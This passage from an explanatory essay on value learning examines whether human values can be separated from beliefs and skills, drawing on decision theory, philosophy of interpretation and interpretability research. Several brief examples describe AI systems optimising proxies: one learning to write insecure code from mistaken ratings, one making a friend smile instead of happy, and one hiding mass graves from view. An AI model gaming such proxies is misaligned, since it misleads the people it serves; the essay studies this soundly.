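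In Lang and Forré's model, the evaluator attaches a fixed worth to each of certain features of behaviour. The rating is the sum of these worths, weighted by how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present. Lang and Forré assume that the developer knows the features, how strongly each is actually present, and how strongly the evaluator believes it is, but not the worths.

In one of their examples, a child rates four stories. The first breaks rules and has a moral, the second has a non-linear plot and a moral, and the third is scary and has a moral. The fourth has three units of non-linear plot and two of moral. The child rates them −3, 1, 0 and 4, in that order. If n is the worth of a non-linear plot and m is the worth of a moral, the second and fourth ratings give n + m = 1 and 3n + 2m = 4, so n = 2 and m = −1. From the other two ratings, rule-breaking is worth −2 and scariness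 is worth 1. Without the third story, the developer couldn't work out the worth of scariness unless they already knew something that determined it, such as that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike morals.

In another example, a programmer rates four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Because they never believe they are looking at a flaw, their ratings fit equally well whether they hate flaws or love them. An AI system trained on these ratings might learn to write insecure code. Adding a fifth piece with a flaw that the programmer notices reveals which is true, even though they still misjudge the other flawed piece. In general, the ratings determine the worth of any possible behaviour whose real combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator believes they have seen.

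Instead of an intervention, this requires a great deal of knowledge about the evaluator. The main theory also assumes that people can give exact numerical ratings, which leaves out the unreliability that β represents. The choice of features also matters. A model with the single feature "goodness" can represent any ratings, but the developer would already have to know the evaluator's values to say how much goodness a behaviour contains.

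Lang and Forré accept that nobody can write down a person's true features and beliefs. They prove that a substitute is enough if it can reproduce every pairing of values and ratings that the true model allows, and if the ratings still lead to a single answer. They suggest building the substitute from the internal features of a large pretrained model, since a person's concepts may be weighted sums of those features, but they don't test this. A larger set of features is more likely to include what the evaluator has in mind, but it can leave more sets of values that fit the same ratings. If a substitute has 10,000 features that can all vary independently, and nothing else is known about how much each is worth, the evaluator has to rate at least 10,000 behaviours.

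## Do people have values that are separate from their beliefs and skills?

A learner can use auxiliary variables or interventions to find a person's value only if the person has one. A square in a picture has a size and position whether or not a network recovers them, because somebody drew it from those numbers, but nobody assembled a mind from a value, a belief and a skill. For the diner whose favourite dish may be sold out, separateness means that the dish could have been worth 6 trips across town to them instead of 4, with no change in their beliefs about supply or in how reliably they choose. Some philosophers and AI researchers have given reasons to doubt that most human wants can vary independently like this.

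### Wanting a friend to be happy

Nadia wants her friend Omar to be happy. She can't observe his happiness, so she infers it from his smile, his voice and what he tells her. The AI researcher John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that most human values, like Nadia's, depend on variables in a person's own picture of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's feelings, rather than on what reaches the person's eyes and ears.

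Suppose Nadia values Omar's happiness at 10 and his unhappiness at 0. She thinks he is happy with probability 0.9 when he smiles and 0.3 when he doesn't. Her choices depend only on how much happiness she expects, so a model that valued a smile at 9 and no smile at 3 would predict them perfectly. Then she learns that Omar smiles at everyone out of politeness, and she lowers the first probability to 0.4. To keep predicting her choices, the model would have to value a smile at 4, as if she cared less, although only her belief has changed. An assistant built on the model might also try to make Omar smile instead of making him happy. Wentworth's example is an AI system that asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. People give lower ranks to worlds in which they notice mass graves, and the system concludes that they want mass killings kept out of the news.

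Attaching the worth to happiness itself may not solve the problem, because people may mean different things by happiness. Suppose Nadia thinks of it as a cheerful mood, while Omar's sister Lena thinks of it as a life that is really going well. Both give Omar's happiness a worth of 10. If his business partner is secretly cheating him, Lena would tell him and Nadia might not. A model that stored 10 for both women would miss this difference in what they want.

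Nadia's probabilities changed while the worth of Omar's happiness stayed at 10, so a model can still give her beliefs and values separate coordinates. But the value can't be separated from the concepts her probabilities are about, so a learner has to recover those concepts before either coordinate means anything.

A model learning a person's values will usually have a different picture of the world from hers. Wentworth argues that if the model adopts her picture, it will make bad predictions wherever she is wrong, but if it keeps its own, the thing she cares about may not appear in it. His extreme example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This may be less troubling than it sounds, since someone who stops believing in ghosts can still look after their family as before.

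Many concepts do match something in the world. Wentworth points out that even an alien would have reason to use the concept of a tree, because examining one tree tells you about others. Happiness may be similar, since a person's sleep, appetite and conversation help predict one another. But a cheerful mood and a life that is going well are both real patterns, and the learner would still have to work out which one each woman means by "happiness".

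Some wants do not show in behaviour. A person may hope that someone who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, though nothing the person does could affect it. Even if they reasoned perfectly, their choices could not show how much they cared. A model could set the coordinate for that want to any number and still fit the data.

### Meat or dairy?

A person planning lunch rarely compares every possible meal. They first divide the possibilities into a few groups, and the philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2025) that this division may itself carry values. She describes Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and kept the rule against mixing meat and dairy. Masha is now an atheist and no longer cares about the rule, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy.

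The question could matter if, for example, Masha picks the group with the higher average and then the best dish in it. Her enjoyment of four dishes is as follows.

| | Spicy | Mild | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Dairy | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 8 | 3 | |

If she first asks "meat or dairy?", she chooses meat and eats the spicy meat dish, and her enjoyment is 7. If she first asks "spicy or mild?", she chooses spicy and eats the spicy dairy dish, and her enjoyment is 9. Her tastes and beliefs are the same in both cases. An observer who saw her eat the spicy meat dish and assumed she had compared all four dishes would wrongly infer that she likes it best.

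The natural response is to count the question as part of her capability, which includes what she attends to. Aronowitz considers a version of this response using the example of a robot in a hedge maze. The robot's designer first fixes its goal, then chooses the way of dividing up the maze that best balances the quality of the robot's plans against the computation needed to make them. A robot that trims the hedges needs to register their height, while one that only has to get out needs just a floor plan. An observer could guess the goal from the division, but the division adds nothing to the goal.

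Human divisions have other origins. In one experiment that Aronowitz cites, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event seemed to begin. The French speakers were more likely to press when someone changed direction, which in French usually calls for a new verb. Revising old divisions whenever values change would also take a lot of mental effort, so some may well outlast the values that produced them.

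The experiment shows that how people divide things up doesn't simply follow from their current goals, but a French speaker who notices a turn on the stairs doesn't necessarily care about turns. Aronowitz reports finding no study of whether values people have abandoned still shape how they divide up their choices. The case for calling such a division a value therefore rests mainly on examples like Hamza, who always picks the option that looks best for birds. When he buys windows, he sorts them into single and double glazing, which matters only slightly to birds, and doesn't think to sort them by whether they have a visible coating, which he knows matters much more.

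On the usual view, Hamza cares fully about birds but plans badly. Aronowitz thinks Hamza is ambivalent, and could become consistent either by planning differently or by caring less. Since Hamza buys the same windows under both descriptions, no record of his purchases could show which is right. Aronowitz's argument doesn't show that the parts are inseparable, because it relies on distinguishing the rewards from the division. But if the argument is correct, an analyst could isolate the rewards perfectly and still leave out some of what a person cares about.

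### Habits that outlast their reasons

A decision-maker can also save effort by storing the results of old plans, as the AI researcher Beren Millidge discusses in *Orthogonality is expensive*. "Orthogonality" usually refers to the claim that engineers could build a highly intelligent system with any goal. Millidge instead asks whether a system that is already running could switch to another goal and work just as well.

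A trained system's values could be separated from its beliefs and capabilities if it had a model of the world, a reward function and a planner as three separate parts. The planner would use the world model to predict what each action leads to and the reward function to rank the results, and engineers could replace any part without changing the others. Many trained systems instead learn directly which action to take, or how much total reward to expect from it, and they may perform badly as soon as the reward changes.

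The person who takes a tram to a restaurant or a bus to a park shows how planning differs from habit. The restaurant is worth 2 and the park 1, so with a discount factor of 0.9, the tram has a total of 1.8 and the bus 0.9. Someone who plans works out these totals afresh every evening, while someone who acts from habit worked them out long ago and now remembers only the results.

| Situation | Takes the tram, planning afresh | Takes the tram, from habit |
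|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 71% | 71% |
| The tram and bus swap destinations | 29% | 71% at first |
| The restaurant's food becomes worthless to the person | 29% | 71% at first |

The stored 1.8 combines the worth of the meal, a belief about the route and a discount for delay. Nobody could recover these three from the number alone, because a meal worth 4 that the person expected to get only half the time would also have produced 1.8. A coordinate that affected this person's choice of tram only through how much the meal is worth to them would therefore correspond to nothing in how they decide.

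The value still exists, but it affects the habit more slowly, through experience. Suppose each ride moves the stored total a tenth of the way towards what the ride turned out to be worth. After the swap, the first tram ride leads to the park, so the tram's total falls from 1.8 to 1.71. An observer who knew the learning rate could calculate from that fall of 0.09 that the park is worth 1. When someone acts from habit, then, the evidence about their values is in how their habits change, and a record of settled behaviour contains very little of it.

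According to Millidge, such systems are common because flexibility is inefficient. Planning at every step takes a lot of computation, and a system ready for any goal has to keep information that its present goal never uses. A system trained on a single reward may not even learn facts that are irrelevant to that reward. Similarly, a person who always rode to the restaurant might never find out where the bus goes, so their beliefs would also depend on what they wanted.

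This general argument about resource use is not based on measurements of people. Millidge places humans somewhere between the extremes, which fits the common observation that people act from habit in familiar situations and plan when something is new and they have attention to spare. A strong chess player who wants a child to win can use the same knowledge of the game to lose, which would be hard to explain if all the skill were tied to winning. One reader replied to Millidge that large pretrained models have a limited flexibility of this kind, because they can pursue any goal that humans would plausibly have. How separate goals are from skills therefore has to be judged case by case, and the answer may differ between how a person plays chess and how they travel to work.

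### Why beliefs and desires still look different

The best evidence for the ordinary distinction between desires and beliefs is how well it explains what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the American philosopher Donald Davidson gives the example of someone who flips a light switch. We explain the action by a desire for light and a belief that the switch will turn it on. If either were different, the person would leave the switch alone. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis held that almost every human being has some set of beliefs and desires that fits our common-sense principles, and that this claim is so well confirmed that we take it for granted.

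This kind of success supports having two categories, but it doesn't determine what belongs in each. The two people who chose the rain voucher for soup both had sensible reasons, even though they had different beliefs about the weather.

Evidence affects beliefs and values differently. Dark clouds make people expect rain, but they don't usually change how much anyone likes soup. Lewis built this difference into the principle of charity. In his refined version, an interpreter should assume that a person has the beliefs we would have formed from that person's experience, and desires that follow from those beliefs and from basic values roughly like ours. This gives the interpreter information that choices alone don't. If both soup-lovers had seen only a reliable forecast of a 50% chance of rain, the interpreter would assume each believed rain was 50% likely, and only one set of utilities would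 then fit their choices. Lewis allowed for exceptions, since a person's upbringing may have made them hasty in drawing conclusions or taught them to like raw eel.

Many wants do respond to evidence, however. De Font-Reaulx describes Miriam, who wants a flu vaccination only because she doesn't want flu. In his formula, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference the person expects it to make to other things they care about. If having flu is worth −10 to Miriam, and she thinks the vaccine would cut her risk from 40% to 10%, being vaccinated is worth −1 − (−4) = 3. If she reads that the vaccine doesn't work, that value falls to 0, but she dislikes flu as much as before. An observer who recorded vaccination as rewarding in itself would be mistaking her belief that the vaccine works for one of her values.

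Only intrinsic values could then have a coordinate that is free of belief, and most of what people say they want would be a mixture of values and beliefs. De Font-Reaulx sees this structure as an advantage, because an observer can use it to infer values that a person has never acted on. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin, like him, doesn't want scorpions in the bedroom, because a scorpion would threaten things that nearly everyone cares about. The same reasoning could identify some of the wants that Wentworth argues cannot be inferred from behaviour.

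It works only as far as people keep their derived values up to date. Someone may stay on a diet for years after they stop believing in the theory behind it, just as the tram rider keeps taking the tram. There is also no agreed list of intrinsic values to start from. De Font-Reaulx calls pleasure and pain the obvious candidates, but says the evidence has not supported them.

### Does an interpreter discover values or assign them?

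Lewis and Davidson thought that an interpreter has to assign a person's beliefs and desires together, rather than beliefs first and desires afterwards, looking for the combination that makes the best sense of the person as a whole. Lewis imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how his body would move in other circumstances, but nothing about his mind. The interpreter must find beliefs and desires that give Karl good reasons for what he does and that satisfy the principle of charity.

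Lewis thinks there is no fact about what Karl wants beyond what the best interpretation of him attributes to him. This makes some of the earlier worries less pressing, because Karl can have values without a separate part of his brain for them, just as a town has a latitude and a longitude without having a separate part for each.

An interpretation can also fit people in general rather than each person separately. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator. A certain hardware state means that a particular number is in register 17, because that is what the state does in calculators of that model. The state means the same in a defective calculator, even though it no longer has its usual effects there. Likewise, Karl might desire fame even if his own behaviour didn't suggest it, because he is in a state that makes most people seek fame.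 On this view, data about other people can be evidence of what Karl wants even when his own behaviour is misleading.

Several interpretations may fit equally well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson compared this to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where the numbers differ but the pattern is the same. The comparison doesn't suit the soup-lovers. Converting a temperature never changes a forecast, but the two interpretations of the rain voucher predict different choices once the person believes the probability of rain is 0.5.

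Hattiangadi and Stefánsson raise a related objection in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*. Jeffrey's theory can leave open which of two events a person thinks more likely, even when the person has a definite opinion. Savage's assumptions would settle the question, but no real person comes close to meeting them. Other theorists add preferences that nobody could observe. For example, an experimenter can offer a choice between chicken with white wine and beef with beer, but no choice would reveal whether someone would rather learn that "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" or that "if it's beef, there will be beer".

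Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also don't think that charity can help an interpreter who starts with no assumptions about a person, because the interpreter would already need to know what the person took their evidence to be and how they weighed it. Ordinary observers do assume that other people learn from experience much as they do, which is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say everyone relies on. The objection is therefore much stronger against the claim that physical facts alone determine what people want than against our everyday judgements. Lewis replied to such objections that if two quite different interpretations both satisfied every constraint perfectly, we could not yet have found all the constraints. He called this a credo, and it is hard to see what could count against it.

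Lewis accepted that there may be no exact answer when every interpretation fits imperfectly, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. Alice's visit to the doughnut shop may be another such case. On one interpretation, she wanted the café meal throughout and gave in to temptation; on another, she wanted the doughnut more once she was close to it. Davidson explained irrational action by supposing that a mind has partly independent compartments, and on that account Alice might have had both wants at once. If the interpretations fit equally well, one of Lewis's suggestions is to accept only what they agree on. Both imply that Alice preferred the café meal when she set out, but they disagree about what she wanted at the door of the doughnut shop, so a model with a single number for how much she wanted the doughnut there would be more precise than the facts.

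## Does access to a model's internals settle which part is the value?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about an observer who sees only behaviour. A researcher with a trained network can also read and change any number the network computes. Armstrong has considered how far such access would help, and he distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent, human or machine.

### The same program with different labels

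With black-box knowledge, a researcher knows only the agent's inputs and outputs, which means knowing what it would do in every situation. White-box knowledge adds the algorithm but not what its parts represent, like a program in which every name has been replaced with a random string. Structured white-box knowledge adds the correct labels, so the researcher also knows which part holds the beliefs, which holds the preferences and which selects the action. Complete knowledge at one level doesn't determine the next, because many algorithms produce the same behaviour and many sets of labels fit the same algorithm.

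Suppose a program chooses between two soup vouchers, one valid if it rains and the other if it stays dry. It stores two lists, (0.5, 0.5) and (4, 2). It multiplies the first entries to get 2 and the second entries to get 1, then takes the voucher with the larger product. A researcher who can see all of this can still label either list as the program's beliefs and the other as its values.

| Labels | Believed chance of rain, dry | Worth of soup in rain, dry | Better voucher if the real chance of rain is 40% |
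|---|---|---|---|
| First list is belief, second is value | 0.5, 0.5 | 4, 2 | Rain (1.6 against 1.2) |
| First list is value, second is belief | 0.67, 0.33 | 3, 3 | Dry (1.8 against 1.2) |

For the second row, the researcher divides the 4 and the 2 by 6, so that they add up to 1 as probabilities should, and multiplies the other list by 6 to compensate. The program's numbers have no units that would rule out this rescaling. But suppose an assistant is meant to choose what the person would choose if they knew the real chance of rain. It has to replace the beliefs and keep the values, and it will choose a different voucher depending on which set of labels it uses.

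The researcher can also redraw the boundaries between modules without changing the algorithm. She could draw the "action selector" around the whole program, which reduces the beliefs and preferences to wires that carry information into it. This is the indifferent explanation of Alice, in which she wants nothing and acts out of habit. Or the researcher could expand the "preferences" to contain everything, which gives the greedy explanation, in which Alice wants to do whatever she does.

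Armstrong proposes specifying much more about what counts as a belief or a preference. For example, we could assume that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. If dark clouds change the first list to (0.75, 0.25) and leave the second alone, the first list is then the belief. But hunger can change someone's desire for soup within hours, and the tram rider who confused two routes might keep confusing them for years. The assumption would wrongly label the desire a belief and the confusion a preference.

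Armstrong would therefore add many others, such as which situations change people's preferences, which behaviour shows a bias, and that a sudden change in what someone wants often comes with a personal crisis. He hopes that a few of these will be enough for a program to work out the rest. He also accepts that beliefs, preferences and biases may be so entangled in the brain that even a long list of examples would not separate them.

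A more basic objection is that none of the parts may be the preference. Suppose a program for the first diner takes the belief p and computes the log-odds of going as 8p − 2. As before, an onlooker can recover the value of 4 by dividing 8 by 2, but the program never does this division, so the value exists only in the onlooker's interpretation. Armstrong accepts that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, but thinks the interpretation may still prove natural once people have worked out what they mean by "preference". It can also be useful. When ice hockey teams switch ends, it is easier to describe what happens next if we separate what each team wants from how it plays, whether or not the players' brains do the same.

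### The person's parts and the model's parts

Even if the diner's brain stores the worth of the dish in one place, a model trained to predict the diner may not store it anywhere. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that an optimal predictor needs only the information that the past gives about the future. This is why a log-odds of 2 was enough to predict our three diners on evenings like those already recorded.

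A model that must also predict what happens when beliefs change needs more than this, but it may still predict better if it doesn't store value and belief separately. Suppose it gives equal probability to someone being the first diner, with v = 4 and p = 0.5, or the third, with v = 2.5 and p = 0.8. Both have a reliability of 2 and go out 88% of the time. If the model stores separate estimates of v and p, it loses the information about which value goes with which belief. Its prediction then also includes a person with v = 4 and p = 0.8, who would go 99% of the time, and one with v = 2.5 and p = 0.5, who would go 62% of the time. Averaging over the four combinations gives 84% instead of the correct 88%.

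Shai and colleagues prove the general version, that separate storage loses nothing if the factors are conditionally independent, meaning that once you know what the model has observed, learning about one factor gives no further information about the others. In their experiments with five hidden factors, separate storage needed 10 dimensions, compared with 242 for joint storage. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, settled on about 10 when the factors were conditionally independent, even when they had room for more. When the factors weren't, the networks still learned the separate version first and moved away from it only gradually, as training kept penalising its errors. So the networks had some tendency to separate factors even where this made their predictions worse. But these were small networks trained on artificial sequences, and nothing suggests that the factors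 a network separates in human data would be values and beliefs.

A model can predict well without relying on the variable researchers expect, and physics provides a clear example. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that predicted the paths of planets accurately. The researchers then trained it further on a small set of examples in which the correct output was the force on the planet. If the model had organised its predictions around Newton's laws, it should have predicted the force correctly in other cases. Instead, the forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law. Researchers could test a model of human choices in a similar way, by training it further on a few people whose values they knew and checking its answers for everyone else.

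### When can a learner find a concept?

Some theorems do give conditions for finding particular concepts inside a model. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, treat a concept as a direction. An unknown one-to-one, differentiable rule produces each record from a list of numbers z, and the level of the concept is a weighted sum a·z. The learner has one ordinary dataset and several others that someone has selected by concept, for instance by keeping mostly people who value the dish at about b. The selection has to follow a bell curve:

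density after selection ∝ ordinary density × exp(−(a·z − b)²/2σ²).

As with interventions, subtracting the logarithm of one density from that of the other cancels the unknown rule, and here it leaves a quadratic in a·z. The theorem also requires the concepts' directions to be linearly independent and the selected levels to vary enough. For any two concepts, some dataset must select on the first but not the second. Finding n concepts then typically takes n + 2 datasets, however many other factors affect the records. Value, belief and capability would take five: the ordinary dataset, one selected on each factor, and one selected on all three at different levels. The ordinary data can have almost any distribution, so the factors may be correlated in it, for example if keen people also tend to be hopeful.

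For values, the hard part is selecting the right people. The learner doesn't have to know which concept each dataset selects on, but whoever collects the data has to select people by how much they want the dish. Selecting frequent visitors would not do this. Neither would selecting people by their expected enjoyment, pv, though that mistake would be harder to notice. If the representation contains log p and log v as directions, then log(pv) = log p + log v is also a direction, and the theorem would let the learner recover this mixture just as well as the value itself. Whether a trained model represents a value as a direction at all is an empirical question.

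Even when every condition holds, the learner recovers the concepts only up to order, scale and a shift. As with auxiliary variables, this doesn't identify which concept is the value or which end of the scale means wanting something more. In simulations with two to four concepts, the average correlation with the true concepts was between 0.86 and 0.98. Rajendran and colleagues also used their framework to make the language model LLaMA more truthful, which raised its accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 25.7% to 29.5%. They assumed that LLaMA already represented truthfulness as a direction, so the result doesn't test the theorem.

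In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues look for unlabelled concepts that control a model's behaviour. In their example, a language model reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, but its answer for accountants depends on gender. Two concepts explain the resulting four classes of behaviour.

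Their theorem assumes that the log-odds between any two classes are a weighted sum of the concepts. It also assumes that for each concept there is a pair of classes where it is the only concept that can, when changed by itself, move a case from one class to the other. Gender meets this second condition for the two middle classes. When both assumptions hold, a learner can recover the concepts up to order and scale.

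Value fails the second assumption if the only behaviours are going to the restaurant and staying at home. A person with v = 4 and p = 0.2 expects to lose 0.2 by going, and giving them either the second diner's value of 6 or that diner's belief of 0.5 would change the decision. Including the purchase from the counter and the bet on supply would help, because belief doesn't affect the purchase and value doesn't affect the bet. But the log-odds of buying at price q, β(v − q), are a weighted sum of concepts only if everyone has the same reliability β. The method might therefore suit a carefully designed set of tasks and a group of equally reliable people.

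Goyal and colleagues tested the method on real biographies with simulated answers. It scored 0.86 out of 1 for separating gender from occupation using the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into thousands of features, scored at most 0.76, even when the researchers used the true labels to pick the best feature for each concept. The method also found two directions behind the model's refusals to answer harmful requests. The researchers interpreted these as harmfulness and topic after seeing where different kinds of request fell along them. They acknowledge that it is hard to check whether the second assumption holds for a real model.

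*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) instead relies on many low-level parts, such as neurons, doing similar jobs, which lets it find high-level variables without labels. Its tests used simulated systems and a network that does arithmetic, where it is much clearer what the high-level variables should be than for a person's wants.

### Is there only one explanation of a network?

A researcher who finds a value in a network may not have found the only one there. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations of a network are unique, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that could each compute XOR perfectly. The circuits had an average of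 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates. More than one explanation remained even after keeping only the simplest. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations, but larger networks had far more.

Large language models also have many circuits for the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied how GPT-2 works out which of two people in a sentence receives something. It found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each scored 100% on their own and shared only 96 connections.

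In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested three other language models on two-step questions. One question mentions the main character of *The Lion King*, and its answer is Scar. Yavuz replaced the activity of 12 neurons with their activity when the model was asked only who the main character was, and the model then favoured Simba. This kind of switch worked for 28 of 32 combinations of model and question. In 17 of the 28, either of two groups of neurons with no member in common was enough to cause the switch. Such pairs of groups were more common when the model had been less sure of its original answer.

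In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, but giving them the activity they had on questions about other countries changed almost nothing. The preference depended partly on those neurons being active, but there was no sign that they held information about the particular country. Neurons that a model relies on to predict a person's choices may likewise hold no information about what that person wants.

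Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but those found with one kind of word generally worked on the others too. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the word groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. If a model stores the same value in several places, a researcher can read any of them. The ambiguity is serious only when the explanations differ on what the stored number means.

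The same problem affects steering. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that some changes to a layer's activity have no effect on the output, at least when the changes are small. Adding one of these to a steering direction gives a different direction with the same effect. In one test, two methods produced directions for sentiment that were about 123 degrees apart, yet their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The test is strong evidence only if each direction had a large effect. But even without it, the argument means that successful steering doesn't establish that a direction represents a particular value.

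*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result about a common test of whether a network implements an algorithm. The researcher copies part of the network's activity on one input into its run on another, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm's would if the matching variable were changed. For a model of the diners, this could mean giving the first diner the second one's value. The researcher may first transform the activity to find the part that matches. If any reversible transformation is allowed, every algorithm that solves the task passes the test on every network that solves it. The main conditions are that the network's layers keep all the information about the input, that each layer can lead to every output, and that the algorithm's steps can be matched to the layers in order. In experiments, the researchers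 got perfect scores even from language models with random weights.

All the explanations of Alice's trip to the doughnut shop predict the same choices, so under these conditions a network that predicts her choices could pass the test for any of them. Allowing only linear transformations prevents this, but assumes that the network stores information linearly. This restriction also can't rule out the negated explanation, in which Alice's preferences and her planner are both reversed, because copying a reward from one person to another has the same effect on the network whether the researcher labels the number R or −R.

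Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who make causal claims about a network's internals should state the assumptions under which those claims follow. A researcher who copies activity from one input to another, for example, must assume that this doesn't switch on a route the network normally leaves unused. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on such assumptions. They report the same for a second sample of 30, but that result is weaker because the coders saw only the papers' abstracts and basic details.

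Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the one we have predicts the network's behaviour and lets us control it. That may be enough for making a chatbot write more formally, but it isn't enough for the assistant choosing a soup voucher, because both sets of labels let us predict and control the program equally well but would lead the assistant to choose different vouchers.

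## Do models separate the factors when they learn from human choices?

The theorems establish which explanations fit the data, but not which of them a trained network will learn. To find out, researchers need to know what the decision-makers want before training begins. They can't directly check what a person wants, so most tests use simulated agents whose rewards the researchers chose.

### Agents with known tastes

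Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network called ToMnet to predict how simulated agents move through small grid mazes. One part condenses an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers. A second summarises what the agent has done so far in the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to make the prediction.

In a simple version, each agent could see the whole maze, planned perfectly and strongly preferred one of four objects. When the list had only two numbers, agents with the same favourite were given similar numbers, although the network received no information about rewards. But these agents differed in almost nothing except their favourite.

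A harder version also varied what the agents could see and remember. Some were blind, some saw a small area around them but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The researchers trained ten agents for each combination of these three kinds and four favourite objects, 120 in all, and tested ToMnet on another 120. They found no clear structure in the eight numbers ToMnet used to describe each agent until they added an information bottleneck, which penalises the amount of information those numbers carry. Two numbers then showed which kind of agent it was, two showed its favourite object, and four carried no information. For blind agents, the numbers for the favourite object stayed at their default, because a blind agent's moves don't reveal what it likes.

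This does separate wants from abilities, but the population made it easier. Every kind of agent had every favourite equally often, so the two factors were independent, which they seldom are in people. The researchers also knew what the numbers stood for because they could colour each agent by its true kind and favourite.

Beliefs were harder to extract. When objects swapped places out of the agent's sight, ToMnet correctly predicted that the agent would keep heading for the old location, so its predictions allowed for false beliefs. But to output an agent's beliefs, it had to be trained on belief reports from the agents themselves. Rabinowitz and colleagues do not expect this method to scale, because an observer rarely has such access to another mind. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes a later network, Trait-ToM, which replaces the list of numbers with "fast weights", network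 weights that change from one agent to the next.

### Learning a bias together with a reward

ToMnet did not have to output an agent's reward. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the reward and the planner as two separate parts. Their planner was a neural network whose layers imitate the steps of a planning algorithm. It took a maze and a reward function as input and returned a policy.

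They simulated twelve demonstrators. Some behaved like Alice, who doesn't foresee the doughnut shop's temptation, and some like Beth, who does. Others planned only a few steps ahead or misjudged the risk of slipping. The researchers scored each inferred reward by planning optimally for it and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned. They also checked how often the learned parts predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved.

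| How the researchers obtained the planner | True reward earned, average of 12 demonstrators | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal choice | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumed softmax errors | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned it from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned it with the reward, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learned it with the reward, starting from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

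The last row shows most clearly that a model can predict actions better without separating the factors better. Without the optimal starting point, the model predicted actions better for all twelve demonstrators, yet the reward it learned was almost useless. That reward also scored the same 2.6% for every demonstrator, as one would expect if training had barely changed it and the planner alone had accounted for the differences in behaviour. This would be close to the indifferent explanation of Alice.

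A model can also infer a good reward while predicting actions poorly. When Shah and colleagues replaced the neural planner with an exact planning algorithm, the inferred reward earned 98.1% for the optimal demonstrator, but the model predicted only 25.7% of its actions. Accuracy was low because several actions are often equally good. With the same planner, the inferred reward earned only 8.7% when the demonstrator made softmax errors, so an exact planner is a good choice only if it matches how the demonstrator plans.

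The successful rows depended on two assumptions. The demonstrator had to plan the same way in every maze, and the researchers had to know either some of the rewards or that the demonstrator was close to optimal. The second assumption rules out the negated explanation, which fits any number of mazes. Known rewards helped most with the noisy version of Alice, raising the score from 75.8% to 98.5%. Knowing people's rewards in 7,000 tasks would mean having already solved most of the problem.

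If the observer does know the person's bias, the bias can make the person's rewards easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so the observer learns nothing about the rewards from the move. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which one it is.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2024) needed less data because they assumed a particular planning algorithm and inferred only each person's goal and how long the person runs the algorithm (their planning budget). In human chess games, the inferred budgets correlated with the players' skill. A planning budget can explain why someone overlooks a distant consequence, but not why they confuse two tram routes.

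*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) uses a model that combines limited planning with several other kinds of error. The researchers applied it to the choices of three language models. In each round of a game, the language model and a scripted partner decided how much to contribute to, or take from, a shared resource. The researchers inferred how much weight the language model put on its own payoff, the partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. At the same time, they inferred five features of its decision-making: precision, discounting of later rounds, the chance of looking only one step ahead, the tendency to repeat an action, and the chance of choosing at random.

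The researchers settled some of the usual ambiguities in advance. They fixed the overall size of the preference weights, because a change in precision could otherwise offset a change in that size. They told the language model the partner's rule so they could treat the model's beliefs about the partner as known. They also used prior probabilities that favoured nearly optimal choices, much as Shah and colleagues started from an optimal planner.

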